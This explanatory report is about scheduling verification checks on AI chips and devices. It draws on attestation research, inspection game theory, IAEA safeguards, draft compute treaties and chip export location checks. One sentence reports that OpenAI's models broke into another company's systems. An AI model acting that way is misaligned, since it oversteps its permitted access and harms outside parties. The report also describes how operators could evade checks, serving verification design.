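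The lower limit on the interval weakens this protection. Suppose malware arrives just after a measurement and needs 40 minutes, and the interval between measurements averages 60 minutes. If the interval is always 60 minutes, the device never catches the malware. If the interval is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 90 minutes, the device catches it 17% of the time. With a constant hazard rate, the device catches it 49% of the time.

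A constant hazard rate needs more storage because the number of measurements varies. A device that averages 24 measurements a day and has 24 slots would lose some results on almost half of all days. With 40 slots, it would lose some on about one day in 1,000.

Measurements can also interrupt important work. An 8 MHz device with 10 KB of memory takes about seven seconds per measurement, which is too long for some safety-critical tasks. Carpent and colleagues consider letting a busy device postpone a measurement, but malware could then pretend that the device was busy. The verifier would need a policy on which excuses to accept, as the Chilean inspectors did for hake claimed to be frozen.

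### Closing the gaps between measurements

Measuring more often can't guarantee that a device catches every short infection. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of malware that needs a million processor cycles to arrive, act and leave. Measuring 4 KB of memory takes 3.6 million cycles. To be sure of catching the malware, the device could never go more than a million cycles without a measurement, so it would spend almost 80% of its time measuring. Random timing doesn't solve this, because even the longest gap would have to be shorter than the infection.

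Deterrence takes far fewer measurements. If random measurements were, on average, ten times as far apart as an infection lasts, they would still catch about 10% of infections.

The paper's own solution is a small circuit that records the time of the latest change to program memory. No software can edit this record, and the device includes it in its next attestation. Malware that deletes itself changes the memory again, so it leaves a new timestamp. The verifier can wait a day or a month between checks and still learn that something changed. On an AI chip, a similar circuit could reveal that someone had replaced the firmware between checks, but not that the chip had trained a forbidden model while running approved firmware.

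Repeating an imperfect measurement can also help. *SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) studies devices that must keep working during a measurement, which gives malware a chance to move around in memory. These devices measure blocks of memory in a secret random order. One pass misses the malware about 37% of the time, but seven passes all miss it less than 0.1% of the time (0.37⁷ ≈ 0.00095). The passes are independent because each uses a new secret order, but an attacker who extracted the key would learn these orders.

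### A game between verifier and intruder

Roy, Kadir and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Remote Attestation*, ask how often to check each device when checks are costly. In their model, the verifier first commits to a probability of checking each device. The intruder sees these probabilities and then decides which devices to attack. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. For each device, the main quantities are:

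- p, the probability that the verifier checks it
- μ, the sensitivity of a check
- G, the intruder's gain from an undetected attack
- L, the intruder's loss if caught
- E, the cost of developing an attack that works on a whole class of similar devices
- A, the cost of using that attack on one device
- C, the verifier's cost for one check

If there is only one device, the verifier catches an attack with probability μp. The intruder's average profit is (1 − μp)G − μpL − E − A, so an attack stops paying once

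p ≥ (G − E − A) / (μ(G + L))

This is the G/(G + L) rule, except that the intruder's costs lower the threshold and imperfect checks raise it. If the threshold is above 1, even checking every time won't deter the intruder, and the verifier needs a more sensitive test.

In the model, the verifier loses whatever the intruder gains, so the verifier should either check with exactly the threshold probability or not check at all. Not checking is better only if the verifier's expected loss from checking, p × C, is greater than its loss from the attack, G.

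With several devices of the same class, the intruder incurs E only once, so the verifier must keep the total profit from attacking them too low to be attractive. Raising p from 0 to 1 on one device cuts the intruder's profit by μ(G + L). If all checks cost the same, the verifier should start with the devices with the most at stake.

### Solving for two devices

Suppose a gateway and a sensor belong to the same class. G and L are both 40 for the gateway and 20 for the sensor. Checks have a sensitivity of 0.8, developing the attack costs 10, and using it costs 2 per device.

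Without checks, the intruder would make 38 from the gateway and 18 from the sensor, less the development cost of 10. Checking a device with certainty would cut the intruder's profit by 64 for the gateway and 32 for the sensor, so the verifier starts with the gateway. Checking the gateway with probability 38/64, or 59%, removes all the profit from attacking it. The intruder would still make 18 from the sensor, or 8 after the development cost. Checking the sensor with probability 8/32, or 25%, removes that remaining profit.

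| Plan that deters the intruder | Gateway | Sensor | Average checks per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 59% | 25% | 0.84 |
| Same probability for both | 48% | 48% | 0.96 |
| Each device separately, ignoring the development cost | 59% | 56% | 1.16 |

The cost of checks can reverse the order. If checking the gateway cost three times as much as checking the sensor, the verifier would get more deterrence for its money from the sensor. The cheapest plan would be to check the sensor with probability 56% and the gateway with probability 44%.

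The game has no set round length. If an attacker needs an hour to benefit from an attack, the earlier detection formula converts the cheapest plan into a schedule. The verifier needs a 47.5% chance of catching an attack on the gateway, which random checks would achieve with an average gap of 74 minutes. For the sensor, the verifier needs a 20% chance, which would require an average gap of 3.6 hours.

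### Testing the model

Roy and colleagues tested some of their assumptions on five Raspberry Pis, which are cheap single-board computers. Two of them ran an irrigation program and a smart-home program. Each check hashed randomly chosen 500-byte blocks of a program's memory. The researchers varied the share of memory checked and ran 500 checks at each level. Both the detection rate and the running time rose roughly in proportion to that share.

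Checking half the memory twice as often therefore takes about the same computing time. By the earlier detection formula, random checks would also be just as likely to catch an attack either way. If each check had a fixed overhead, fewer, more complete checks would be better.

They then simulated 50 devices in five classes, with randomly chosen gains, costs and sensitivities. The verifier did better with the optimal plan than by never checking, always checking or using the best single probability for all devices. Always checking deterred the intruder, but with more checks than necessary. Never checking and using a single probability both left attacks profitable. Like the G/(G + L) rule, the simulation assumes a rational intruder who knows the probability of being checked.

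### What one attestation costs

Designers seem to choose intervals largely by judgment. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *ESAU* that the studies they consulted offer no practical standard. Keylime, an attestation system that uses a security chip, checks every two seconds by default. Hsu and colleagues thought this too frequent for large networks and chose intervals of 30 to 60 minutes. Between these checks, each device examines its own state every two to five seconds and reports any change.

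Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, measured how the interval between reports affects detection time and processor use. Their system attests the behavior of AI agents on a supercomputer, not the state of its chips. With reports every 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds, it detected problems after about 0.05, 0.5 and 5 seconds, and the verifier used 0.439%, 0.039% and 0.0039% of the processor's time. Reporting a tenth as often therefore uses about a tenth of the processor time but takes ten times as long to reveal a problem.

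*EnclaveX* (2026) provides the most relevant timing for AI hardware. It attested an NVIDIA H200 GPU together with the protected virtual machine using it. The verifier ran on the same computer and skipped some steps, so a full remote check would probably take longer. *TPM-Attest* (2026) timed attestation meant to prevent video game cheating on a desktop PC. This is closer to the problem of checking AI chips because the suspected cheater is the PC's owner.

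| Hardware | Time for one attestation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GHz board, 10 MB of memory | 0.29 seconds | Carpent and colleagues |
| Raspberry Pi 4 with a security chip | 0.53 seconds | Hsu and colleagues |
| Server with an H200 GPU | 1.16 seconds | *EnclaveX* |
| Desktop PC, first time | 15.0 seconds | *TPM-Attest* |
| Desktop PC, later times | 2.98 seconds | *TPM-Attest* |

*Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) found that measuring a virtual machine's operating system kernel took up to 1.1 seconds, which is far too long for programs that run for milliseconds. But an AI chip that stopped for 1.16 seconds a day would lose only 0.0013% of its time, and one that stopped that long every hour would lose 0.03%. Lost computing time is therefore a poor reason to attest a chip's firmware rarely.

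The exception is a training job in which one paused chip holds up all the others. Suppose 10,000 chips work on one job, and each stops to attest for 1.16 seconds a day at a different time. The job would lose 3.2 hours a day, or 13% of its time. If all the chips attested at the same random moment, the job would lose about a second a day. The real loss could be smaller, because a GPU may be able to keep working during an attestation.

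Checking devices simultaneously can also catch malware that checks at different times would miss. Frolikov, Prapty and Kim (2025) point out in *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* that malware could infect one device after its check while another is still waiting for its own. The verifier would then wrongly conclude that both were clean. To prevent this, they have every device measure itself at the same time. A verifier of AI chips could do the same to stop an operator from moving a forbidden run onto chips that have just been checked.

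### When the owner is the suspect

Most of these schemes assume an honest owner and an outside intruder who can take over a device's software but not tamper with its hardware. But an AI chip's operator has the hardware and may be the one breaking the rules. If the operator learned the secret key in a self-measuring chip, it would know all future measurement times. The verifier should therefore choose the times itself, using a secret that isn't stored in the chip.

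An operator would also face lower costs than the intruder in the game, because it already has access to its chips and can spread the cost of developing a way to cheat over all of them. If both of the intruder's costs fell to zero in the two-device example, the verifier would have to check each device with probability 62.5%, which is 48% more checks than in the cheapest plan.

Tamper resistance can raise these costs again. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that imperfect tamper resistance is enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for most actors and, for states, leaves evidence that an inspector could find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states. One option it describes is to put the chip and a security processor that both sides trust in a casing that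 makes the chip destroy itself if anyone tampers with it. Fitting the casing requires temporary access to the chip, and each side must be confident that the other hasn't hidden a backdoor in the design.

Firmware that monitors a chip's work must also stay in place between checks. Baker and colleagues suggest verifying this with randomly timed requests that require a fast answer, a secure counter that shows whether anyone has swapped the firmware, or outside sensors such as electricity meters.

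Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer assume in *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (2017) that physically tampering with a device takes it offline for a while, typically hours to weeks in a specialized laboratory. In their scheme, one device regularly sends out a new secret, called a heartbeat. The others can get it only if they have the previous one, so a device that misses a heartbeat can't rejoin the network unnoticed. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024), a survey, describes several other schemes that also assume tampering takes a device offline for a while.

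The heartbeat period can be at most half the shortest time that tampering takes, because only then is a device certain to be absent for one whole period during tampering. If tampering takes at least six hours, the period can be at most three hours. The original scheme relies on a trusted network operator, so for AI chips the verifier would have to send the heartbeats.

The verifier would also have to deal with chips that go offline for innocent reasons. If each chip needed a repair once every three years on average, an operator with 100,000 chips would have about 91 absences a day. The verifier could physically inspect a random 5% of these chips before readmitting them, which would take four or five inspections a day. If an operator tampered with 60 chips, the verifier would have a 95% chance of inspecting at least one of them.

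## Nuclear inspections and deadlines for detection

Most of the schedules so far aim for a chance of detection high enough that cheating isn't worth the risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons, also works to deadlines. It tries to notice missing material early enough for others to react before a country could turn it into a bomb. A chip verifier would likewise need to catch cheating before a model is finished if the model would be so valuable that no realistic penalty outweighs it.

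### From kilograms to inspection dates

The IAEA starts with the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate assumes that the country has already built the necessary factories, tested the process and made the other parts. According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the deadline for detection should roughly equal the conversion time unless inspectors have good evidence that the country has no secret nuclear activities.

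The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's current glossary. The deadlines come from IAEA (2014), a report to the agency's governing board.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
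| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For highly enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, and the times are the same as for plutonium in a similar form.

The deadlines only loosely match the conversion times. A country with plutonium metal might need ten days to turn it into bomb components, a third of the time the deadline allows. The country would still have to assemble the bomb, but organizing a response would also take time.

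The deadline determines how often inspectors come, and a target detection probability determines how much they check. The standard targets are 20%, 50% and 90%, with higher ones for material that is closer to use in a weapon. If a store holds N similar containers and a country would have to empty D of them to get a significant quantity, the number to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft. Suppose a store has 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A country would have to empty four, so inspectors must check 88 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one of those four, 32 for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance.

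These numbers depend heavily on the significant quantity. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the quantities for weapons-usable material should be about eight times smaller. One container would then hold more than a significant quantity of plutonium, so inspectors would have to check 180 of the 200 containers for a 90% chance of detection.

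Monthly inspections don't guarantee detection within a month. If each inspection has a 50% chance of finding a theft, half of all thefts will go unnoticed past the deadline, and it takes four inspections to raise the chance above 90%. Inspectors also don't always keep to the schedule. In 2000 they fully met the deadlines at 85% of the facilities with weapons-usable material, according to FDD (2017), an American research institute.

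The IAEA used to plan its inspections from a standard list of activities for each type of facility. The agency said in 2014 that this led inspectors to focus on completing the list rather than on what the activities were meant to detect. It has since shifted toward analyzing the steps each country could take to get a bomb and prioritizing the most important ones.

### Visits without warning

A country that knows when inspectors are coming can borrow material from another site for the day, or replace missing fuel with dummies. Under standard agreements, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice before routine inspections at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. It can also make some inspections without notice. By 2014 it had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 countries, and for short-notice inspections at 46 facilities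 in 13 countries.

The short-notice inspections at nuclear fuel factories work particularly well with record-keeping. The operator regularly sends records of its receipts, products and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, often daily, and can't take them back. Inspectors then arrive on a random date and compare the records with the material. As with the hashed records in Cankaya's design, the operator has to commit to its records before it knows which part will be checked.

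These visits burden the inspected country. Its operators must keep the mailbox up to date and have staff available to receive inspectors on any working day. Operators of enrichment plants must also open the halls that contain the centrifuges, whose design is secret. The IAEA limits what inspectors do there, for example to looking around, measuring radiation and taking samples. It first consults the country and the operator about whether they can meet the practical conditions.

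Random visits can also reduce the burden of inspection by replacing some scheduled ones. Standard agreements limit the total amount of routine inspection, for example to 50 person-days a year for a reactor. An AI agreement could limit the total time inspectors spend at a data center without fixing the dates, as long as the limit is high enough that inspectors rarely reach it.

### One inspection in two periods

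When to use a limited number of inspections is also one of the oldest questions in game theory. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, trace it to Melvin Dresher, who in the 1960s studied how to check compliance with arms control treaties. In his game, an inspector spreads a few inspections over a larger number of periods. The other side wants to cheat once and can see each inspection as it happens. An inspection catches only cheating that occurs in the same period, so these are snapshot checks.

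The simplest case has two periods and one inspection. Suppose successful cheating is worth 1 to the operator and getting caught costs it 1. The table shows what the operator can expect from each choice in the first period:

| | Operator waits | Operator cheats now |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects now | +1 | −1 |
| Verifier saves the inspection | 0 | +1 |

In the top left, the verifier has used its only inspection, so the operator can safely cheat in the second period and gains 1. In the bottom left, the operator knows an inspection is coming and doesn't cheat at all.

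Let p be the chance that the verifier inspects in the first period. Waiting is worth p to the operator, and cheating immediately is worth (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. The verifier does best by making these equal, which gives p = 1/3. The operator then gains 1/3 on average whichever it chooses. If the verifier tossed a coin instead, the operator would wait and gain 1/2 on average. The verifier should therefore usually save its inspection, because the operator can cheat safely once the inspection is used up.

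von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the game for any number of periods and inspections, and lets the operator cheat more than once. The verifier's best probabilities turn out not to depend on how many times the operator intends to cheat, provided that the penalty is proportional to the gain. This is useful because a verifier would rarely know the operator's plans. von Stengel also shows the value of commitment. If the verifier publicly commits to the same probabilities, the operator obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain.

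But the operator will still cheat once the inspections run out. von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency instead of a fixed number. The two-period game shows why this would help. Suppose the verifier tosses a separate coin in each period to decide whether to inspect. It still makes one inspection on average, but sometimes it makes two and sometimes none. The operator now faces a 50% risk of inspection whenever it cheats, so its average gain falls from 1/3 to zero. With 12 periods and exactly six inspections, von Stengel's formula gives the operator an average gain of 0.18, and separate coin tosses again reduce it to zero.

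### False alarms and delays

Dresher's model assumes that inspections are error-free and that it doesn't matter how long detection takes. Later work relaxes both assumptions. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. A statistician ordinarily accepts a certain rate of false alarms and then looks for the test that misses the fewest real effects. An inspector also faces an opponent who can choose whichever form of cheating the test is worst at detecting. According to von Stengel, Rinderle (1996) added false alarms and missed violations to games with several stages, and Avenhaus and Canty (2005) studied games in which the timing of detection matters.

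The timing of inspections affects how long cheating can go undetected. Suppose a full audit at the end of each year will find any violation, and the verifier can make one extra inspection during the year to find it sooner. Both checks reveal past violations. If the extra inspection always comes mid-year, an operator that starts cheating right after a check goes undetected for six months.

Choosing the inspection date at random helps only if the operator can't see the inspection happen. If it can't, the best random schedule reduces the average delay before detection to 37% of a year, or about four and a half months, whenever the operator starts cheating. If the operator can see the inspection, it can cheat from January until the inspection, or wait for the inspection and then cheat until the end of the year. These two delays always add up to a year, so at least one of them must average six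 months or more. A single visible inspection on a random date therefore can't do better than one on a fixed date in June.

As with sampled chips, more checks mean more false alarms. The IAEA generally sets the false alarm rate of its statistical tests at a low level such as 1%. At that rate, an honest operator tested every month has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm a year. With a test every five days, the chance is 52%.

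### When penalties can't do the job

To use the G/(G + L) rule, the verifier must estimate what an operator would gain from cheating and lose if caught. The verifier may be able to do this for a company that faces a fine. But suppose a state thinks that having the most powerful AI in the world is worth 100 times as much as any sanctions would cost it. Deterring that state would take a 99% chance of detection, even if it always lost the AI when caught.

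The penalty for a state that cheats is also hard to predict. The IAEA can report a country to the United Nations Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons through years of sanctions.

Setting a deadline doesn't require an estimate of either number. The verifier needs to know how early other countries would have to learn of a violation to stop it, and how large a risk of failure they will accept. Early detection may also deter the state, because it has less reason to start a project that others will probably stop, but the schedule doesn't rely on deterrence.

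Deterrence and early warning were competing aims in nuclear inspections in the 1980s. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) describes a wide range of views on how quickly inspectors needed to detect diversion. Many countries were putting more emphasis on assurance that nobody had diverted material, and less on deterring diversion through the risk of early detection.

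For the 60-day training run, suppose other countries need 30 days to respond. The verifier must then detect the run within its first 30 days. With random snapshot checks and a sensitivity of 0.5, the detection formula gives the following average gaps:

| Target chance of detection | Gap for detection by day 30 | Gap for detection by day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67 days | 134 days |
| 50% | 22 days | 43 days |
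| 90% | 6.5 days | 13 days |
| 95% | 5 days | 10 days |

A 95% chance of detection within 30 days therefore requires a check about every five days. This is 27 times as many checks as are needed to deter an operator that would lose, if caught, four times what it gains from cheating.

The verifier should base the deadline on the fastest run the operator could manage, just as the IAEA assumes a country has already prepared everything except the nuclear material. If the operator had enough chips to finish in 40 days and a response took 30 days, the verifier would have ten days to detect the run. It would then need to check every 40 hours on average.

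### What AI proposals have adopted

The most detailed draft treaty so far has a counterpart to the significant quantity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility.

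The chip limit also works like a conversion time. At their full rated speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so the coalition would have a long time to find a hidden cluster of that size. The same chips could reach 10^22 operations, the threshold for monitoring, in about a week.

Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips at monitored facilities, so no one would need to calculate how long to wait between visits. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant monitoring in the chips will later allow fewer inspections. The coalition would use challenge inspections, among other methods, to find undeclared chips. Its penalties would include sanctions and visa bans, but it would also disrupt dangerous AI projects directly if necessary. Early detection matters because it leaves time to intervene.

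*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) contains the closest proposal for AI companies to the IAEA's unannounced visits. It proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. The evaluators would examine how a company monitors and restricts the AI agents it uses internally, and whether its models behave as intended. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems.

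Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence because AI companies change their systems so quickly. Where this isn't yet possible, they recommend periodic reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. They also discuss random, unannounced reviews, which would make it harder for a company to tidy up its documents or influence what staff say.

They see several practical problems with surprise visits. The company may need time to vet the evaluators, prepare computers for them and arrange supervision. It might have to pull staff from other work or pause a large training run. Surprise also adds little when what is under review is hard to change quickly. A company could deal with some of these problems by vetting a pool of evaluators in advance and keeping computers ready for them.

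In their version, the company would know that a review could happen within an agreed period, but not when. If this meant exactly one review each quarter, a company reviewed in the first week would know that it faced no other review for the next 12 weeks, so the agreement should let the number of reviews per quarter vary.

These assessments examine how a company manages risk and aren't meant to catch a secret training run. Charnock and colleagues mention that they could be extended to check compliance with future limits on the pace of AI development. Quarterly reviews would be far too rare for that unless the evaluators could also see reliable records of how the company had used its chips between reviews.

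### Is AI too different from plutonium?

The most serious problem with the nuclear comparison is speed. Turning spent fuel into a bomb takes months because the chemistry and metalwork are slow, whereas a training run goes faster with more chips. At their full rated speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours, and 10^24, the limit in the draft treaty, in less than three. Real runs would be slower, but the deadline for detecting a violation at a large data center could still be only hours.

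Human inspectors who visit every few days couldn't meet such a deadline, though automated checks might. Even if every check was certain to detect the 28-hour run, a verifier would need random checks about every four and a half hours to have a 95% chance of catching it before it was half finished. Firmware checks are quick enough, but the verifier would need workload checks, which are much less developed.

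The verifier could also try to slow the operator down by restricting the connections between its chips. If the operator could use no more than 1,000 of its H100s on one job, the same run would take about 116 days. But developers have become better at training over slow connections, so the restriction might not keep working.

A second objection is that nobody knows the significant quantity for AI. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computing that a given capability requires. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, so they set their limits low and would let the coalition change them. The dispute over the IAEA's quantities shows that inspectors can work with an uncertain threshold, but a chip verifier would have to shorten its deadlines each time the threshold fell.

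Inspectors can also learn what a nuclear plant has been handling by wiping a surface with a cloth and analyzing particles a few thousandths of a millimeter wide. A finished training run leaves no similar evidence on a chip unless the chip was set up to keep a log. Random sampling of secure logs, as in Shavit's scheme, would partly make up for the lack of physical evidence.

Finally, a schedule covers only the sites that inspectors know about. In 2024, 137 countries gave the IAEA its broadest standard access, but the agency could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. A chip register like Shavit's is meant to close this gap, but it would have to include the many chips already in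 use. Scher and colleagues would look for these chips using sales records, electricity data, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

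## Location checks on exported AI chips

Export controls may be the first rules that governments enforce with regular checks of AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since 2022, and Congress is close to requiring a way to check where exported chips end up. A smuggled chip usually stays where it is, so the violation lasts and it's acceptable for the verifier to find it a few days late. It's harder to decide what to do when a chip doesn't respond to a check.

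### How a ping limits distance

Ping-based location verification uses trusted servers, called landmarks, at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. As in other attestations, the signature identifies the chip, and the fresh number rules out a reply saved from an earlier check.

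Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, and nothing travels faster. The signal has to reach the chip and come back, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 150 km. If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds, it must be within 300 km of that server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen or next door to the landmark on a congested network. Signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, cables rarely take the shortest route, and the operator can add delay on purpose. Using several landmarks narrows the chip's possible location to the area where the circles around them overlap.

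Each millisecond the chip spends computing the signature also adds 150 km to the limit, so the reply has to be very quick. The full attestation of an H200 server described earlier took 1.16 seconds, long enough for light to travel to a point 174,000 km away and back.

A verifier could get smaller circles by assuming typical internet speeds instead of the speed of light. But *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the American policy institute IAPS, warns that an operator with a private fiber line could then seem closer than it is by answering faster than expected. The report estimates that delay-based methods are precise to roughly 10 to 1,000 km. CSET's estimate is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

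A rough location is often sufficient for export controls, because the verifier only needs to show that a chip isn't in a forbidden country. The landmark must be closer to the chip than the border is. For a data center 150 km from the border, even a landmark in the same building must receive the chip's answer within one millisecond. Satellite positioning is more precise, but IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake it.

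### Smuggling and the cost of getting caught

Smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's October 2026 interview with Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers behind CSET's report on chip tracking. That is over 600 chips a day, and enough in total to fill one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is very uncertain. Indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but nobody knows what share of the total they account for. If half of all smuggling is hidden, the true total is twice the known amount, and if 90% is hidden, it's ten times.

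Some known cases are large. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion in servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which summarizes NBC. Prosecutors also allege that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of NVIDIA, helped divert chips to China, which the company denies.

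The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, learns of smuggling from trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, says a small budget and outdated technology hold the agency back. The administration has requested $450 million for it in 2027, which Avellar thinks would still not be enough. Reuters found that American authorities have also hidden trackers in some shipments they considered risky, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Unlike a ping, a tracker can show where chips go before anyone installs them.

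Charges against smugglers don't show what they actually lose. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows up to 20 years in prison and civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. Large companies do pay penalties. In July 2025, for example, the Justice Department announced that Cadence, which makes chip-design software, would pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

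Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $10 million and sells them for $15 million. If getting caught costs it the $5 million profit plus a $20 million fine, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it, because the fine is four times the profit. But a shell company with nothing left to seize would lose almost nothing beyond the profit, so only near-certain detection would deter it. The threat of prison can deter only people whom American authorities can arrest.

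An AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a note from the American law firm Morrison Foerster, describes enforcement that now extends to freight forwarders, banks and data-center operators. Many of these companies have licenses, assets and future business to lose, so a lead that identifies one of them could deter more smuggling than one that identifies only a shell company.

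### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026 (quoted at length in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The bill would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them.

Under the bill, the location-check mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. The options include pings and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The Commerce Department would decide which to use, and one is enough, so the bill doesn't guarantee that any chip will have to respond to a ping. It also doesn't set how often checks must happen.

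| Step | Deadline in the March 2026 version | Deadline in the May 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a mechanism on exported chips | 1 year after enactment | 180 days |
| Final rule on reporting | 1 year after enactment | 180 days |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 2 years after enactment | 1 year |
| Require stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | Up to 2 years after the assessment | – |

If the bill became law this month, the first requirement could take effect as late as December 2027 and the stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030. The department may also decide not to require the stronger mechanisms. Rehman notes that these dates are the latest allowed and wants the department to move much faster.

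The reporting rule matters more for checking than the deadlines. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still outside forbidden countries, including when there is evidence of tampering. The original Senate bill required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A chip that stops responding is poor evidence of diversion, but it does count as a failure to confirm the chip's location. However, the committee's version also allows "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism, and the department decides how long that is.

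Another clause would allow but not require the department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Without such a record, it would be hard to notice that a chip had never responded to a location check.

The Chip Security Act is now part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved an earlier version of the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). By December 9, all three were in the House's final text, and Congress was on track to pass the defense bill within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The Act wasn't yet law, and its details may have changed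 since the March committee version.

### Should the audits be random?

Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects to the word "periodic". She argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise those being inspected can move anything incriminating before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same reason.

The evidence of chip smuggling is that chips are missing, so to hide it the operator would have to bring them back or show the auditor something else. Auditors can prevent substitution by checking serial numbers and requesting a signed reply from each chip. But 1,000 chips fit in 125 ordinary servers, which a cargo plane could return in a day or two. If audits happened every January, the chips could spend 11 months of each year in China.

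If audits are rare and the operator knows the dates, it can bring a diverted chip back for each one, which turns a lasting violation into a temporary one. This criticism is right for annual audits but matters much less for daily pings, because an operator can't fly a chip home every day. The bill's word "periodic" also allows random dates, and the Commerce Department could require them in its rules without a change to the bill.

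### Supporters, chipmakers and NVIDIA

Supporters say location checks would help exports as well as security. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and approving more sales, which lets more chips be smuggled. The group says that if BIS could verify where chips were, it could approve more sales and concentrate on smugglers. It also says that location pings would reveal only a chip's approximate region and nothing about the models or data on it.

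Three companies that develop tracking technology, including GeoComply, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill and acknowledged that they would benefit from it. BIS has already required applicants for one kind of foreign data center authorization to be able to show that their chips haven't left the country, and it named delay-based checks as one possible method, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

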